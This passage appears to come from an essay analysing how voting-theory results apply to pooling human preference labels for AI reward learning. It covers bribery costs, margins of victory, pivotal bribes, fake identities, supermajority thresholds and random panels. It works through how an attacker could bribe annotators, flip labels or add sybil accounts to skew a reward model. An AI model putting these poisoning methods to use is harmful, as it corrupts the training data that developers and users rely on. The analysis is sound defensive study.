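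Counting the types of control that each rule resists is a poor way to choose between rules. Faliszewski and colleagues compare 22 types, constructive and destructive. Copeland voting resists all 11 constructive types and plurality resists only 8, but plurality resists 16 of the full 22 and Copeland 15. Copeland's resistance to constructive control doesn't help a designer who mainly fears that someone will block a particular answer by adding many other answers to the vote.

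Copeland's resistance to bribery also depends on how the briber pays. Faliszewski and colleagues studied microbribery, in which the briber pays separately for each comparison changed, with participants whose comparisons may form a cycle (*a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*). In that setting, destructive bribery is easy to compute, and so is constructive bribery if ties earn a full point or nothing. They left the constructive problem open for the usual version, where ties earn half a point. RLHF data fits this setting because people's choices between pairs need not form a ranking.

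### Objections to hardness as protection

NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, as inputs grow without limit, and Neveling points out that it doesn't make any specific instance hard. This is a weaker guarantee than cryptography needs, because a good code has to be hard to break for almost every key. A resistant voting rule may have only a few difficult cases, which real participants might never produce.

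In 2008, Faliszewski and colleagues defended worst-case results as a sensible first step, because if an attack is easy in every case, there is no point in asking how often it is hard. They also objected that studies of typical cases depended on particular assumptions about how preferences are distributed, and sometimes on unproven assumptions. These are good reasons to prove worst-case theorems, but they don't show that a rule with such a theorem is safe to deploy. In 2010 they called typical-case results very relevant to anyone trying to protect elections, and noted that such studies had covered misreporting and the computation of winners but not control.

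Many AI votes are also small. With ten options, an attacker who wants one of them to win can test all 512 sets of the others that could be deleted. Having few participants also helps the attacker. The benchmark that Gordienko and colleagues examined has 24 datasets, so a developer choosing which ones to train on has about 16.8 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can test.

A short list of options has few possible rankings, however many people take part. Three options have 6 rankings, and four options, the number of answers per prompt in OpenAI's survey, have 24. Participants with the same ranking and price are interchangeable, so a bribery plan only needs to state how many people to take from each ranking and how many to move into each. For three options that is 12 whole numbers. Faliszewski and colleagues first gave an algorithm that tries all such plans. With n participants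 and m options it needs up to n<sup>2·m!</sup> attempts, which means n<sup>12</sup> for three options and n<sup>48</sup> for four. These numbers are polynomial in n but too large to be practical. Writing the problem as an integer linear program, a list of inequalities with whole-number unknowns, works much better. Lenstra proved that such programs can be solved efficiently when the number of unknowns is fixed, and standard optimisation software accepts them.

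The difficulty of computing an attack might protect a small vote against the addition or deletion of weighted participants, but, as with bribery, only when the weights are enormous. In *Weighted Electoral Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2013) proved that this kind of control is NP-complete under the Borda count even with three options. The proof again uses Partition. Suppose one participant of weight 16 ranks the options *b*, *p*, *a*, and the organiser may add people with weights 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 who rank them *a*, *p*, *b*. Each addition lowers *b* relative to *p* but raises *a*, so *p* comes first, in a tie, only if the added weights total exactly 16.

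Attackers can also accept an imperfect plan. For plurality bribery with weights and prices, an approximation scheme finds a bribe whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the minimum, though it takes longer as the percentage shrinks. The 2013 paper gives fast approximation algorithms for adding and deleting weighted participants when each ballot approves a fixed number of options. In the failed Partition example, the difficulty was in deciding whether a budget of 21 was enough. With a budget of 22, the briber buys the participants with weights 8 and 14 and wins by 22 to 20.

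The approach also assumes that P and NP differ, which nobody had proved by December 2026. If they were equal, every "resistant" in the table would become "vulnerable", at least in theory. This is the least pressing objection, because the others would still apply even if someone proved that P and NP differ.

These theorems assume that the attacker knows every participant's preferences, which makes attackers look stronger than they are in practice. Hemaspaandra and colleagues note that hardness under full information carries over to any natural model that also covers attackers who know less. Easiness doesn't carry over, so a vote labelled vulnerable may be quite safe from an outsider who can't see the ballots. That safety depends on the ballots staying secret, so a leak could end it.

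### Does the argument carry over to reward learning?

The theorems concern whether an attacker with a given budget can make an option win or lose. Someone attacking a reward model usually has a looser aim, such as making a chatbot speak more favorably of a product or a government. Reward models give scores, so raising the score of one kind of answer may influence training even if that answer doesn't rank first. The attacker therefore needs only a good enough attack, whereas most of the difficulty in the hardness proofs comes from having to hit a target exactly.

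For pooled comparisons, an attacker can find even the best attack in a simple case with little more than sorting. Suppose the fit orders answers as a Borda count does, answer A leads, and an attacker who wants to end its lead pays the same amount for each comparison that a labeler switches. The attacker picks a challenger, B. Switching a comparison that A won against B closes the gap by two wins. Switching one that A won against some other answer, or that B lost to some other answer, closes it by one. The attacker therefore plans to buy the comparisons between A and B first and then the others, works out the cost of such a plan for every possible challenger, and carries out the cheapest.

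In real reward learning, a neural network generalises from the answers people compared to answers nobody has seen, so an outsider can't easily predict what one changed label will do to the finished model. This uncertainty may deter some attackers, but it comes from missing information, as with secret ballots, and no theorem in the table guarantees it. An attacker with a similar dataset can train their own model and test changes on it. A developer who picks Copeland voting over the Borda count because it is "resistant" would be relying on a computational difficulty that a realistic attack may not face. The number of reports an attacker has to change, the subject of the next section, is a better guide to safety than the time it takes to choose them.

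### Language models as strategic participants

In 2008, Faliszewski and colleagues gave another argument that computational difficulty can protect a vote. They expected many future votes to take place among software agents that would have "neither human intuition nor the computational ability to solve NP-hard problems". Language models, which now act as voters in some experiments, fit this description less well because they can reason in words and write code to search for a solution. It is still unclear how well they can work out, unaided, a lie that would benefit them, even in a small vote.

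*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 600 elections, each with five voters and three, four or five options. The elections are divided evenly among plurality, Borda, approval, instant runoff and Copeland. The model can get a better result by submitting a false ballot in exactly half of them. It receives its own true ranking, the other four ballots, the rule and the order for breaking ties. The prompt has four versions, which ask the model either to vote sincerely, to get the best result it can, to bear in mind that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory. A program tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, to grade each answer exactly.

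The paper specifies a run of 9,600 answers from four model configurations but reports no results for any language model. It does report results for some simple strategies, as a comparison for later results. In the 300 elections where a voter can gain by lying, exhaustive search always finds a false ballot that helps, honest voting never does, and a random ballot does 22.01% of the time. A random ballot does best under instant runoff, at 29.93%, and worst under Borda, at 12.81%. These percentages don't measure how often lying helps in general, because the designers chose equal numbers of elections where it does and doesn't.

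A rule with a low score for random ballots can still be easy to exploit. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to exploit and instant runoff was difficult, the reverse of the order for random ballots. This is a bad sign for RLHF, which resembles a Borda count, although the networks voted in elections with at most 21 voters and 6 options.

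The benchmark limits each answer to 256 tokens, a couple of hundred words at most, so a low score could mean only that the model had too little room to work through the alternatives in writing. An agent that can run code could copy the grading program's method and try all 120 rankings in a fraction of a second.

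## What does it cost to buy enough participants?

The cost of bribery depends on how many reports the briber must change and how much each change costs. In voting theory, a result's *margin of victory* is the smallest number of reports that must change to alter it. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) describes a result as robust when this margin is large.

Suppose 1,000 participants choose between two answers, and A beats B by 520 to 480. Twenty bribes produce a tie, and the twenty-first makes B win by 501 to 499. Someone who can only add participants needs 41 new supporters of B (521 to 520), and someone who can only remove participants has to remove 41 supporters of A (480 to 479). As in the earlier example with twenty participants, a bribe closes the gap by two, and an addition or a removal closes it by one. For a gap of g reports:

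$$\text{bribes} = \lfloor g/2 \rfloor + 1, \qquad \text{additions or removals} = g + 1$$

*Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015) calculates how many ballots would have to be altered, and how many added, to change the result of an instant-runoff election. It covers both because the number that matters depends on what could go wrong. An official who has lost some ballots, for example, needs to know how many added ballots could change the result.

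With more than two options, the gap between the top two can be a poor guide to how many bribes are needed. Under the Borda count with ten options, bribing one participant who ranked the leader first and the challenger last can close the gap by 18 points. The gap can be even more misleading under instant runoff. Suppose 35 participants rank A first, 33 rank the options B, C, A and 32 rank them C, A, B. C drops out, its supporters move to A, and A beats B by 67 to 33, so overturning the final round would take 18 bribes. But if one participant switches from B, C, A to C, B, A, then B drops out instead and C beats A by 65 to 35, so the true margin is one. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017) notes that people often use the final-round figure as a stand-in for the true margin.

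### Paying by the size of the change

Faliszewski and colleagues let a briber rewrite a participant's whole ranking for a single price. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009), in *Swap Bribery*, object that people may be readier to exchange their second and third choices than to turn their ranking upside down. In swap bribery the briber therefore pays for each exchange of two neighbouring options. The price π(a, b) of moving b above a can differ between participants and between pairs, and turning ranking v into ranking w costs

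$$\text{cost}(v \to w) = \sum_{(a,b)\,:\; a \succ_v b,\; b \succ_w a} \pi(a,b)$$

The sum includes every pair that the two rankings order differently. Elkind and colleagues proved that the cheapest way to change one ranking into the other swaps each of these pairs exactly once. If a participant who ranks the options A, B, C charges 6 dollars to swap A and B, 2 to swap A and C, and 1 to swap B and C, a complete reversal costs 9 dollars and a change to A, C, B costs 1. In the earlier example with twenty participants, B trailed A by one Borda point, so a single swap of A and B is enough and the briber would pay 6 dollars.

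Elkind and colleagues see shift bribery, which only moves the favoured option up, as a model of ordinary campaigning that promotes one candidate without comparing the rivals. *Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management* (2010) likens swapping two candidates in a voter's ranking to running an advertisement that compares them. The price need not be money, and *Complexity of Manipulation, Bribery, and Campaign Management in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2013) also counts the time a campaign takes.

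These models suit persuasion, where a small change of mind takes less effort than a large one. A flat price is more realistic when the briber buys obedience, because a participant who has agreed to submit whatever the briber dictates, or has sold their account password, has little reason to charge by the swap. With only two answers to compare, as in most RLHF, a report can change in only one way, but the price can still vary, because it is probably easier to persuade someone to switch when they find the two answers almost equally good.

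The price of changing a participant's ranking may depend more on which positions change than on which options are involved. *Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, 2026) studies prices of this kind, which make it expensive to displace a participant's favourite and cheap to reorder the bottom of the list. In one version, each position carries some esteem, and swapping two options costs the difference in esteem between their positions plus a fixed fee. If the top three positions carry 10, 4 and 3 units and the fee is 1, swapping first and second place costs 7 and swapping second and third costs 2. Prices can also rise with the number of people bribed, since a briber would start with those who are easiest to convince. *How to Tamper with a Parliament* (2026) allows for this with a cost function that never falls as more votes move.

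Finding the cheapest set of swaps is NP-hard under many voting rules, but a large population can make the computation easier. Koutecký and colleagues treat such a population as a continuous mass, of which an attacker can buy any fraction. This makes many bribery problems easy to compute, including shift bribery under the Borda count, although Borda swap bribery with arbitrary prices stays hard. The share of participants who must be bribed can also fall as the population grows. If a tie counts as success, overturning a 3 to 2 vote takes one bribe, or 20% of the participants, while overturning a vote of 3,000 to 2,000 takes 500 bribes, or 10%.

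The briber's exact goal also affects the plan. Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, study Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with participants' rankings on the fewest pairs. In their example, three participants rank the options A, B, C, two rank them A, C, B and one ranks them C, B, A. The rankings A, B, C and A, C, B tie with five disagreements each. If an attacker who favours A, C, B removed the C, B, A participant, that ranking would have only three disagreements, but A, B, C would win with two. Removing an A, B, C participant instead would make A, C, B win, with four disagreements to A, B, C's five. Jain and Thakur proved that an attacker who only wants to keep a ranking's disagreements within a set limit can quickly plan the cheapest bribes, whether participants charge a flat price or a price per swap in their ranking. Planning the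 cheapest bribes to make that ranking win is computationally hard with flat prices and an open problem with per-swap prices. Someone who only wants to nudge a reward model in some direction has the easier kind of goal.

### Large votes and the square-root law

It seems natural that a bigger vote is harder to buy. How much harder depends on how evenly the participants are split.

If each of 10,000 participants tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, the gap between the two totals is typically around 100, the square root of 10,000. Ten bribes change the winner about 15% of the time, and fifty change it about two times in three. With a million participants, the typical gap is 1,000, and ten bribes change the winner only 1.5% of the time. To succeed two times in three, the briber needs 500 bribes, which is ten times as many for a vote a hundred times bigger.

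If 52% of participants favour A, as in the 520 to 480 example, the gap grows in proportion to the number of participants, and a vote with a million participants would require 20,001 bribes. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, analysed votes in which participants draw their rankings independently from the same distribution and the number of options is fixed. Xia proved that, under almost all common voting rules, as the number of participants n grows, the number of reports an attacker must change, add or delete is almost certainly zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite because the attack can't work. The theorem doesn't establish which case is most common. Xia took it as further evidence that computational difficulty is a weak barrier, since an attacker can roughly estimate the number of reports needed without any computation.

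A later theorem drops the assumption that everyone's ranking comes from the same distribution. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, imagines an adversary who picks a distribution for each participant from an allowed set, so as to make the result as easy to influence as possible. Each participant's ranking is then an independent draw from their distribution. For many common rules, including Borda, and many allowed sets, the chance that some coalition of at most B participants could change the winner is of order

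$$\min\left\{\frac{B}{\sqrt{n}},\, 1\right\}$$

Each extra member adds about the same amount to a coalition's chance of success, until the coalition's size reaches the order of √n. A coalition that prefers the last-placed option has a much harder time making it win. Under Borda with m options, a coalition of B members does so with a chance of order (B/√n)<sup>m−1</sup>, so with four options, doubling the coalition multiplies the chance by about eight.

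The formula shows how risk changes with the size of the coalition and the vote, but it doesn't give the probability for any particular vote, because the hidden constants can be exponentially large in the number of options. It also requires every participant to have at least a small chance of submitting every possible ranking. Xia calls this the model's major limitation, and it poorly describes labelers who would never put an obviously dangerous answer first. Another strong assumption is that participants' rankings are independent, since people who read the same news or instructions can err together. To allow for this, Xia lets a second adversary rewrite a fixed share of the rankings after they are drawn. The chance of influence then no longer shrinks as the vote grows, however small that share is.

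Recruiting more participants therefore protects well where they have a clear common view, but it helps much less on questions that divide them evenly, where an attacker has the most to gain.

### The pivotal bribe

So far the briber has had to pay for every changed report. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that a briber who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes may be able to buy a majority for almost nothing.

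In the 2004 working paper that preceded the article, three neighbours jointly own a green space. A developer offers a very low price for it, and the sale goes through if at least two neighbours vote yes. Say each neighbour would lose 1,000 dollars from the sale. The developer promises each of them one cent for a yes vote, plus 1,000 dollars if that vote is pivotal, meaning the sale would have failed without it. The table shows one neighbour's gain or loss in dollars.

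| The other two vote | This neighbour votes no | This neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| No, no | 0 | 0.01 |
| Yes, no | 0 | 0.01 |
| Yes, yes | −1,000 | −999.99 |

Each neighbour gets one cent more by voting yes than by voting no, whatever the others do, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then pivotal, so the developer keeps every promise by paying three cents in total, while the neighbours lose 3,000 dollars between them. Agreeing beforehand to vote no doesn't help, because each neighbour would still gain a cent by breaking the agreement. If one person had owned the land, the developer would have had to pay 1,000 dollars.

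The trick depends on several assumptions, and Dal Bó works out what happens when most of them fail. Let L denote each neighbour's loss from the sale.

| Premise | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The briber sees how everyone voted and can base each payment on all the votes | The briber has to cover the full loss of two neighbours, 2L |
| The neighbours believe the briber would pay the large sum if it fell due | The promise doesn't offset the risk of casting the deciding vote |
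| They care about the result and the money, but not about how they themselves vote | If a yes vote also carries a personal cost c, the bill is the smaller of 2(L + c) and 3c |
| They cannot make binding agreements with each other | They can agree to fine anyone who votes yes, which raises the price |
| There is only one briber | Competition ends the free purchase, though it can survive if entering the contest costs a rival something |
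| The decision needs less than unanimity | Every yes vote is decisive, so the briber owes 3L |

The first premise matters most. In a majority vote with 1,001 participants who would each lose 1,000 dollars, pivotal bribes cost about 10 dollars if the briber can see the votes. If ballots are secret and the briber can only promise payment when the proposal passes, the briber must fully compensate 501 people, which costs 501,000 dollars. A briber who knows the vote totals could base more complicated offers on them, but Dal Bó thinks these would be fragile and would probably require advertising the bribes.

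A supermajority requirement doesn't stop pivotal bribes, because they work at any threshold short of unanimity. Choosing one participant at random to decide does stop them, at least in this form, because each person's vote decides the result with probability 1/n whatever the others do. Voting yes then gives a participant an expected loss of L/n, so a briber who can see the votes could buy all n for about L in total. That is much more than a few cents, but only about what it would cost to bribe a sole owner.

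### When participants bribe each other

The briber may also be a participant. Suppose three people choose by majority between A and B. Two of them value A at 10 dollars more than B, and the third values B at 15 dollars more than A. The third can pay one of the others 12 dollars to report a preference for B. The briber gains 3 dollars and the bribed participant gains 2, while the remaining participant loses 10.

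Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, asked which rules never leave room for such a deal. The rules may charge or pay participants as well as choose an option. Suppose honest reports lead to option y and payments m, and a false report by participant i would lead to y′ and m′. With v for the true value a participant places on an option, a bribe b from participant j to participant i is worthwhile for both if

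$$v_i(y') + m'_i + b > v_i(y) + m_i \quad\text{and}\quad v_j(y') + m'_j - b > v_j(y) + m_j$$

A rule is bribe-proof if no pair of participants can make such a deal and nobody can gain by lying alone. Schummer proved that, with finitely many options and a sufficiently rich range of possible values, the only bribe-proof rules are constant, meaning they choose the same result whatever anyone reports. The range is rich enough if a participant's values can shift gradually from any admissible set to any other, and if for any option there are always other admissible values that favour it more strongly. Mizukami (2003) reached the same conclusion in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* without the first condition and with a weaker form of the second.

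To see why, imagine one participant's values changing gradually until the rule switches from one result to another. At the switching point that participant is indifferent between the two, so anyone else who prefers one of them can get it by paying the participant a tiny amount. The only way to prevent this is for the switch to leave everyone else exactly as well off as before. Charging people for their influence, as some well-known mechanisms do, isn't enough in general.

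Some useful rules are bribe-proof when the range of values is narrower. A median is bribe-proof if everyone loses at the same constant rate as the result moves away from their ideal point. Schummer gives another example, in which two people in neighbouring offices each have an air conditioner. One machine is quiet, so its owner decides freely whether to run it. The other is noisy and reduces the neighbour's comfort by one unit, so its owner must pay the neighbour one unit to run it. Neither person has any reason to bribe the other. Letting users adjust their own chatbots would work the same way, so long as one user's settings don't affect anyone else, but this doesn't carry over to a default that all users share.

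A rule fails the theorem's test if it leaves any opportunity for bribery, however rare or small, so a rule that fails may still be safe in most votes. The theorem also assumes that the two participants know each other's values and trust each other to keep the deal, although it still holds if part of every bribe is lost on the way. Schummer cites work by Crémer showing that when participants don't know each other's values, some payment rules for choosing between two options are safe from pairs, though none is safe from groups of three.

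### Buying labels

Bribing paid annotators differs from bribing the three neighbours because a contractor may never use the finished chatbot. L, the loss from a worse result, is therefore probably close to zero, and a briber mainly has to cover the personal cost c, such as the risk of losing the work. With L at zero, Dal Bó's formula sets the price at c for each person in the majority the briber needs, so checks on annotators that raise c also raise the price.

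Pivotal bribes need a result that one vote can decide, such as a yes-or-no vote on a written principle or on releasing a model. In pooled reward learning, each comparison shifts the scores slightly and no single label clearly decides the outcome, so it is simpler for a briber to pay for each changed label.

The number of people to bribe can be much smaller than the margin of victory suggests, because the margin is measured in reports and one person can supply many. If the 1,000 reports in the 520 to 480 example are comparisons from a pooled dataset, a labeler who supplied 21 of the comparisons that A won could reverse the result alone. OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec was less exposed to this because it limited how many prompts each participant saw.

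If one firm supplied all the labels and could change them before delivery, a briber would need only one deal instead of hundreds, but that deal might be expensive. The firm would know that its decision settles the result, so pivotal bribes wouldn't work, and it would want compensation for the contract it might lose. Dividing the work among several firms does little to raise the number of deals needed when the vote is close. If ten firms each supplied 100 comparisons with the same 52 to 48 split, one firm could still reverse the overall result by switching 21 of its labels. But its own split would then be 31 to 69, and a developer who compared the firms would have a good chance of noticing.

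That comparison is possible only if the developer knows where each label came from. In Dal Bó's analysis of secrecy, voters in a general election answer to nobody for their vote, so public ballots would only help a briber. For legislators, public votes let constituents replace those who sell out, and if the personal cost of a bad vote is high enough (c of at least 2L with three voters), public voting does not make bribery cheaper. Paid annotators are more like legislators, provided the developer can tell a bad label from an honest minority opinion.

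Complete secrecy would make it harder for a briber to check what a bribe had bought, but it would also remove some quality checks. The PrivacyAlign project could not delete all of a careless annotator's work without a link between annotators and their labels. Taking the median of individual reward models also requires knowing which comparisons came from the same annotator, and rules based on cross-group agreement require knowing which annotators usually disagree with each other. A pseudonym for each annotator is enough for all of these, as long as outsiders can't match it to a person. Developers who publish their data could remove or reshuffle the pseudonyms first, but that would make it harder for other researchers to look for suspicious annotators.

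Even then, annotators working from home could show a briber their screens, whereas a polling booth is supposed to stop voters from showing anyone how they voted.

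## What happens when participants are added, copied or removed?

A limit on how many reports each participant may submit works only if every participant is a different person. Someone who opens ten accounts can get round it without bribing anybody. Computer scientists call such fake or duplicate identities *sybils*. They affect the totals in the same way as real people recruited for their known opinions, so both are electoral control by adding participants. Faliszewski and colleagues also count copying existing software agents as adding participants. Their examples of deleting participants include an attack on a computer network that stops some votes from arriving on time, and a department chair who schedules a vote for a day when one research group is away at its annual conference.

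The earlier results on how hard it is to compute which participants to add matter less when the added participants are fake, because whoever invents them can also choose their ballots.

### Rules that extra identities cannot exploit

A rule is false-name-proof if no participant can gain by taking part under several identities. Majority voting is not false-name-proof, because a second account gives someone a second vote. Letting one randomly drawn participant decide isn't either, because someone with ten accounts has ten chances of being drawn.

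A rule that always produces the same result is false-name-proof but useless. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, therefore added two conditions: the rule must treat all options alike (neutrality), and nobody may gain by staying away (participation). The rules that meet all three conditions, including those that use chance, are exactly the ones that work like this:

1. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random and disregards the reports.
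2. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every participant prefers the same one, that option wins. If they disagree at all, a coin flip decides.

Votes have little effect under such rules, even if the fixed probability in the first step is zero. In the earlier example, the twenty participants disagree about every pair of answers, so A, B and C would each win a third of the time. If all twenty ranked A first, A would still win only two times in three, because one draw in three pairs B with C. With ten answers, everyone's favourite would win one time in five.

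Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, give an argument that helps explain this for rules that don't use chance. Suppose a newcomer has the same ranking as an existing participant. The extra ballot can't improve the result for people with that ranking, or the existing participant would have had a reason to cast it under a false name. It can't make the result worse for them either, or the newcomer would have done better to stay away, so the result stays the same. Repeating the argument removes every duplicate, so 100 votes for A and one for B must give the same result as one vote for each. A neutral rule that doesn't use chance can't choose between A and B when they are tied. Bonifacio and Fioravanti proved that no such rule satisfies participation, meaning that nobody does better by staying away, and also withstands people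 who merely repeat their honest ballot.

Better rules exist when preferences have a simple structure. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a theorem by Fioravanti and Massó about choosing a set of items when participants judge each item separately. If honesty must also be in everyone's interest and every set must be a possible result, each item must require either at least one supporter or unanimous support. A list of principles for a chatbot could thus contain every principle that anyone wants, or only those that everyone wants. Principles often interact, though. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a hiring committee member who would gladly appoint either of two professors but thinks that appointing both would cause chaos in the department.

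### When extra identities cost something

Conitzer's theorem assumes that extra identities are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, instead let each vote after the first cost its owner *c*, measured as a fraction of what that person gains if their favourite wins. With two options, *a* votes for A and a smaller number *b* for B, the most responsive false-name-proof rule makes A win with probability

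$$\min\left\{1,\; \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(a-b)\right\}$$

unless *b* is zero, in which case A wins outright. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.15, a lead of 5 to 2 gives A a 95% chance, and any lead of four or more is decisive. Leads too small to be decisive become rarer as the number of participants grows, so in large votes the majority's choice almost always wins.

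The rule is weaker when the stakes are high, because c is the cost of an extra account relative to what the voter would gain from the result. If a company would gain a million dollars and can open accounts for a dollar each, its c is one in a million, and the rule would have to leave the result partly to chance unless the lead was at least 500,000 votes. Wagman and Conitzer's example of a cost was the effort of solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, to open an email account. AI systems can now solve many CAPTCHAs.

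Supporters can also defeat the rule by sharing the cost of extra votes. Suppose A and B have two supporters each and an extra vote costs c = 0.15. If A's supporters agree to cast one extra vote each, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the most responsive rule that withstands such agreements, but it gives A only a 66% chance when A leads 5 to 2. If c is 0.1 and A has between one third and two thirds of the support, the less popular option wins at least 40% of the time in very large votes.

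### Requiring a supermajority for change

Another approach lets fake participants have some influence but limits what they can do with it. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) require only that fakes cannot change the status quo against the will of the real participants. The idea of making the status quo an option in every vote comes from *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017). Because their rule favours the status quo, it isn't neutral, and Conitzer's theorem doesn't apply to it.

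Let s be the share of votes that are fake. In the worst case, every fake participant votes for the change. If exactly half of the real participants do too, the change gets

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

of all votes. A change that gets more than this must have the support of a majority of the real participants. With any lower threshold, the fakes could push through a change that slightly less than half of the real participants want. If 200 of 1,000 votes are fake, s is 20% and the threshold is 60%. A change with 601 votes then has at least 401 of the 800 real ones. The organiser can get the same result by adding 200 imaginary votes for the status quo and using a simple majority.

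The fakes may also vote against a change, which then needs votes from 601 of the 800 real participants, or about 75%. Even if all the real participants support the change, it passes only if their share of the votes, 1 − s, is greater than the required share, (1 + s)/2. The fakes' share, s, must therefore be below one third.

| Fake share of votes | A change needs more than | Real support needed if all fakes oppose it |
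|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% of all votes | more than 50% |
| 10% | 55% | more than 61% |
| 20% | 60% | more than 75% |
| 30% | 65% | more than 93% |
| One third | two thirds | impossible |

To set the threshold, the organiser needs to know s, the share of participants who are fake. Shahaf and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample of participants, for example by looking at their social media profiles. An organiser who finds 20 fakes among 200 accounts (10%) might assume 15% to be safe and set the threshold at 57.5%. But language models can write convincing profiles, so the inspection may miss some fakes, and the true share may be higher than the estimate from any sample.

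Abstention weakens the guarantee further, as Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, showed. Suppose there are R real people, N of whom don't vote, and F fakes, all of whom do. If a change must have the support of a majority of all real people, including those who stay away, it needs more than F + R/2 votes. The real people who do vote can supply at most R − N. The guarantee is therefore compatible with change only if

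$$F + N < \frac{R}{2}$$

With 900 real people and 100 fakes, the guarantee holds only if fewer than 350 of the real people stay away. Meir and colleagues proved that no rule does better if nothing is known about how the absent people would have voted. If the real people who vote are a random sample of all the real people, it is enough for fakes to cast less than a third of the votes. Turnout in online votes is often very low. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. At that turnout, no rule can provide the guarantee without assumptions about the absent people, even if there are no fakes.

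### What is the status quo for a new AI system?

A supermajority requirement protects whatever is already in place, good or bad. If 20% of votes are fake and all are cast to keep a practice, the practice can survive even though 74% of real participants want to end it. If the college admissions chatbot described earlier left out the Pell Grant by default, the students who need the grant would have to persuade far more than half of the participants to get it included.

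When a vote to repeal a law fails, the law stays in force, but the right status quo is less obvious for an AI system that nobody has used yet. In a vote on releasing a model, the natural status quo is not to release it, so fake participants could not force a release, although with a third of the votes they could block one. In a vote on a new principle, the status quo is the existing document. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote and approved their own document, so a high threshold would protect the company's choices from real users as well as fake ones.

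When participants compare two new answers to a prompt, neither is the status quo. A developer could use the previous model's answer as the default. Many developers already do something similar during RLHF when they penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting version, though they do so to keep training stable. A new system has no previous version, so whoever writes its first default gains the advantage that the threshold gives to existing arrangements. To reduce this advantage, a developer could let carefully verified participants choose the first default by simple majority, and use the higher threshold only for later changes.

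### Drawing participants at random

An organiser who fears being swamped by large numbers of accounts can invite people at random from a verified list instead of accepting everyone who turns up. Suppose the list has 100,000 names and an attacker controls 1,000 of them. If only 2,000 other people take part in an open vote, the attacker has a third of the votes, which is enough to block any change under the supermajority rule. On a random panel of 500, the attacker can expect only about five seats.

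This stops an attacker from gaining influence through higher turnout, but it leaves the attacker's share of the list unchanged. Someone who controls 30% of the names can expect 30% of the seats on a panel of any size. A larger panel only reduces the chance of getting many more seats than that. Such an attacker wins a majority on a panel of 12 about 4% of the time, and practically never on a panel of 500. If a single random participant decides, as in one of the six designs, the attacker has a 30% chance of choosing the result.

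The draw also gives less protection if many people decline. An attacker who controls 1% of the names gets about 9% of the seats if all of those names accept but only one in ten of the others do. Paying people to attend would help. A panel is also cheaper to bribe than the whole list, so the organiser should keep its members' names secret until they have finished. Meir and colleagues suggest that people outside the panel could delegate their votes to whichever member is closest to their own view. They found that this works well with the supermajority rule even when few real people vote directly.

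### Checking identities

Random selection can't correct for fake or missing people in the list it draws from. Stronger identity checks make fake identities more expensive to create, but they usually exclude more real people too.

| Check | What an attacker needs for each extra identity | Who may be excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | A few minutes, or a program that opens accounts | Very few people |
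| Phone number | A cheap SIM card or a rented number | People who share a phone or have none |
| Vouching by existing participants | Contacts who vouch carelessly or dishonestly | Newcomers and people with few contacts |
| Government document | A forged or stolen document, or a corrupt official | People without papers, and people afraid to give the authorities their name |
| Fingerprint or iris scan in person | Another real person | People far from a registration site, and people who refuse the scan |

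Even the strongest of these checks does not stop an attacker from paying real people to register and hand over their accounts. Requiring government documents also lets a state influence who takes part, which matters if the AI system serves people in many countries.

The formula for abstention roughly shows when a stricter check is worthwhile. Because F + N counts fakes and missing real people equally, a check that removes 50 fakes but puts off 80 real people leaves the vote less secure by this standard. The trade-off is easier for paid labelers, because the company has to identify them anyway to pay them. A public consultation depends more on people who would take part only if it were quick and anonymous.

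### Removing opponents

An attacker who can't add identities can try to keep opponents away. Baum mentions the violence that Ku Klux Klan members and other white Americans used to stop Black Americans from voting, and employers who refuse to give staff time off on election day. In the formula above, each person kept away adds one to N. The worst-case guarantee already covers an attacker who chooses whom to keep away, provided the organiser still counts absent people in R.

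Killing participants also removes them from R, as in Baum's earlier example of two countries. He thinks that general prohibitions on murder will tend to limit such attacks, and that shifting the combined values significantly might require large-scale killing, which is generally done by states. He is especially concerned that an attacker might misjudge the consequences. For example, governments had considered nuclear war for decades before researchers discovered nuclear winter, a worldwide environmental effect that would threaten the attacker too.

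Baum thinks Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, so the genocide against them also changes what a system would value. He writes that to ignore past killing is in effect to accept that "might makes right". A correction would be hard to calculate, because diseases brought from Africa and Eurasia might have killed many people in the Americas even if the European migrants had meant no harm.

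Governments can also influence who will exist to be counted later. Baum cites Israel's fertility policy, which aims in part to maintain a Jewish majority, and the many countries that have used forced sterilisation to limit the size of particular groups. Identity checks don't protect against population policy, because everyone it adds is a real person.

### Minds that can be copied

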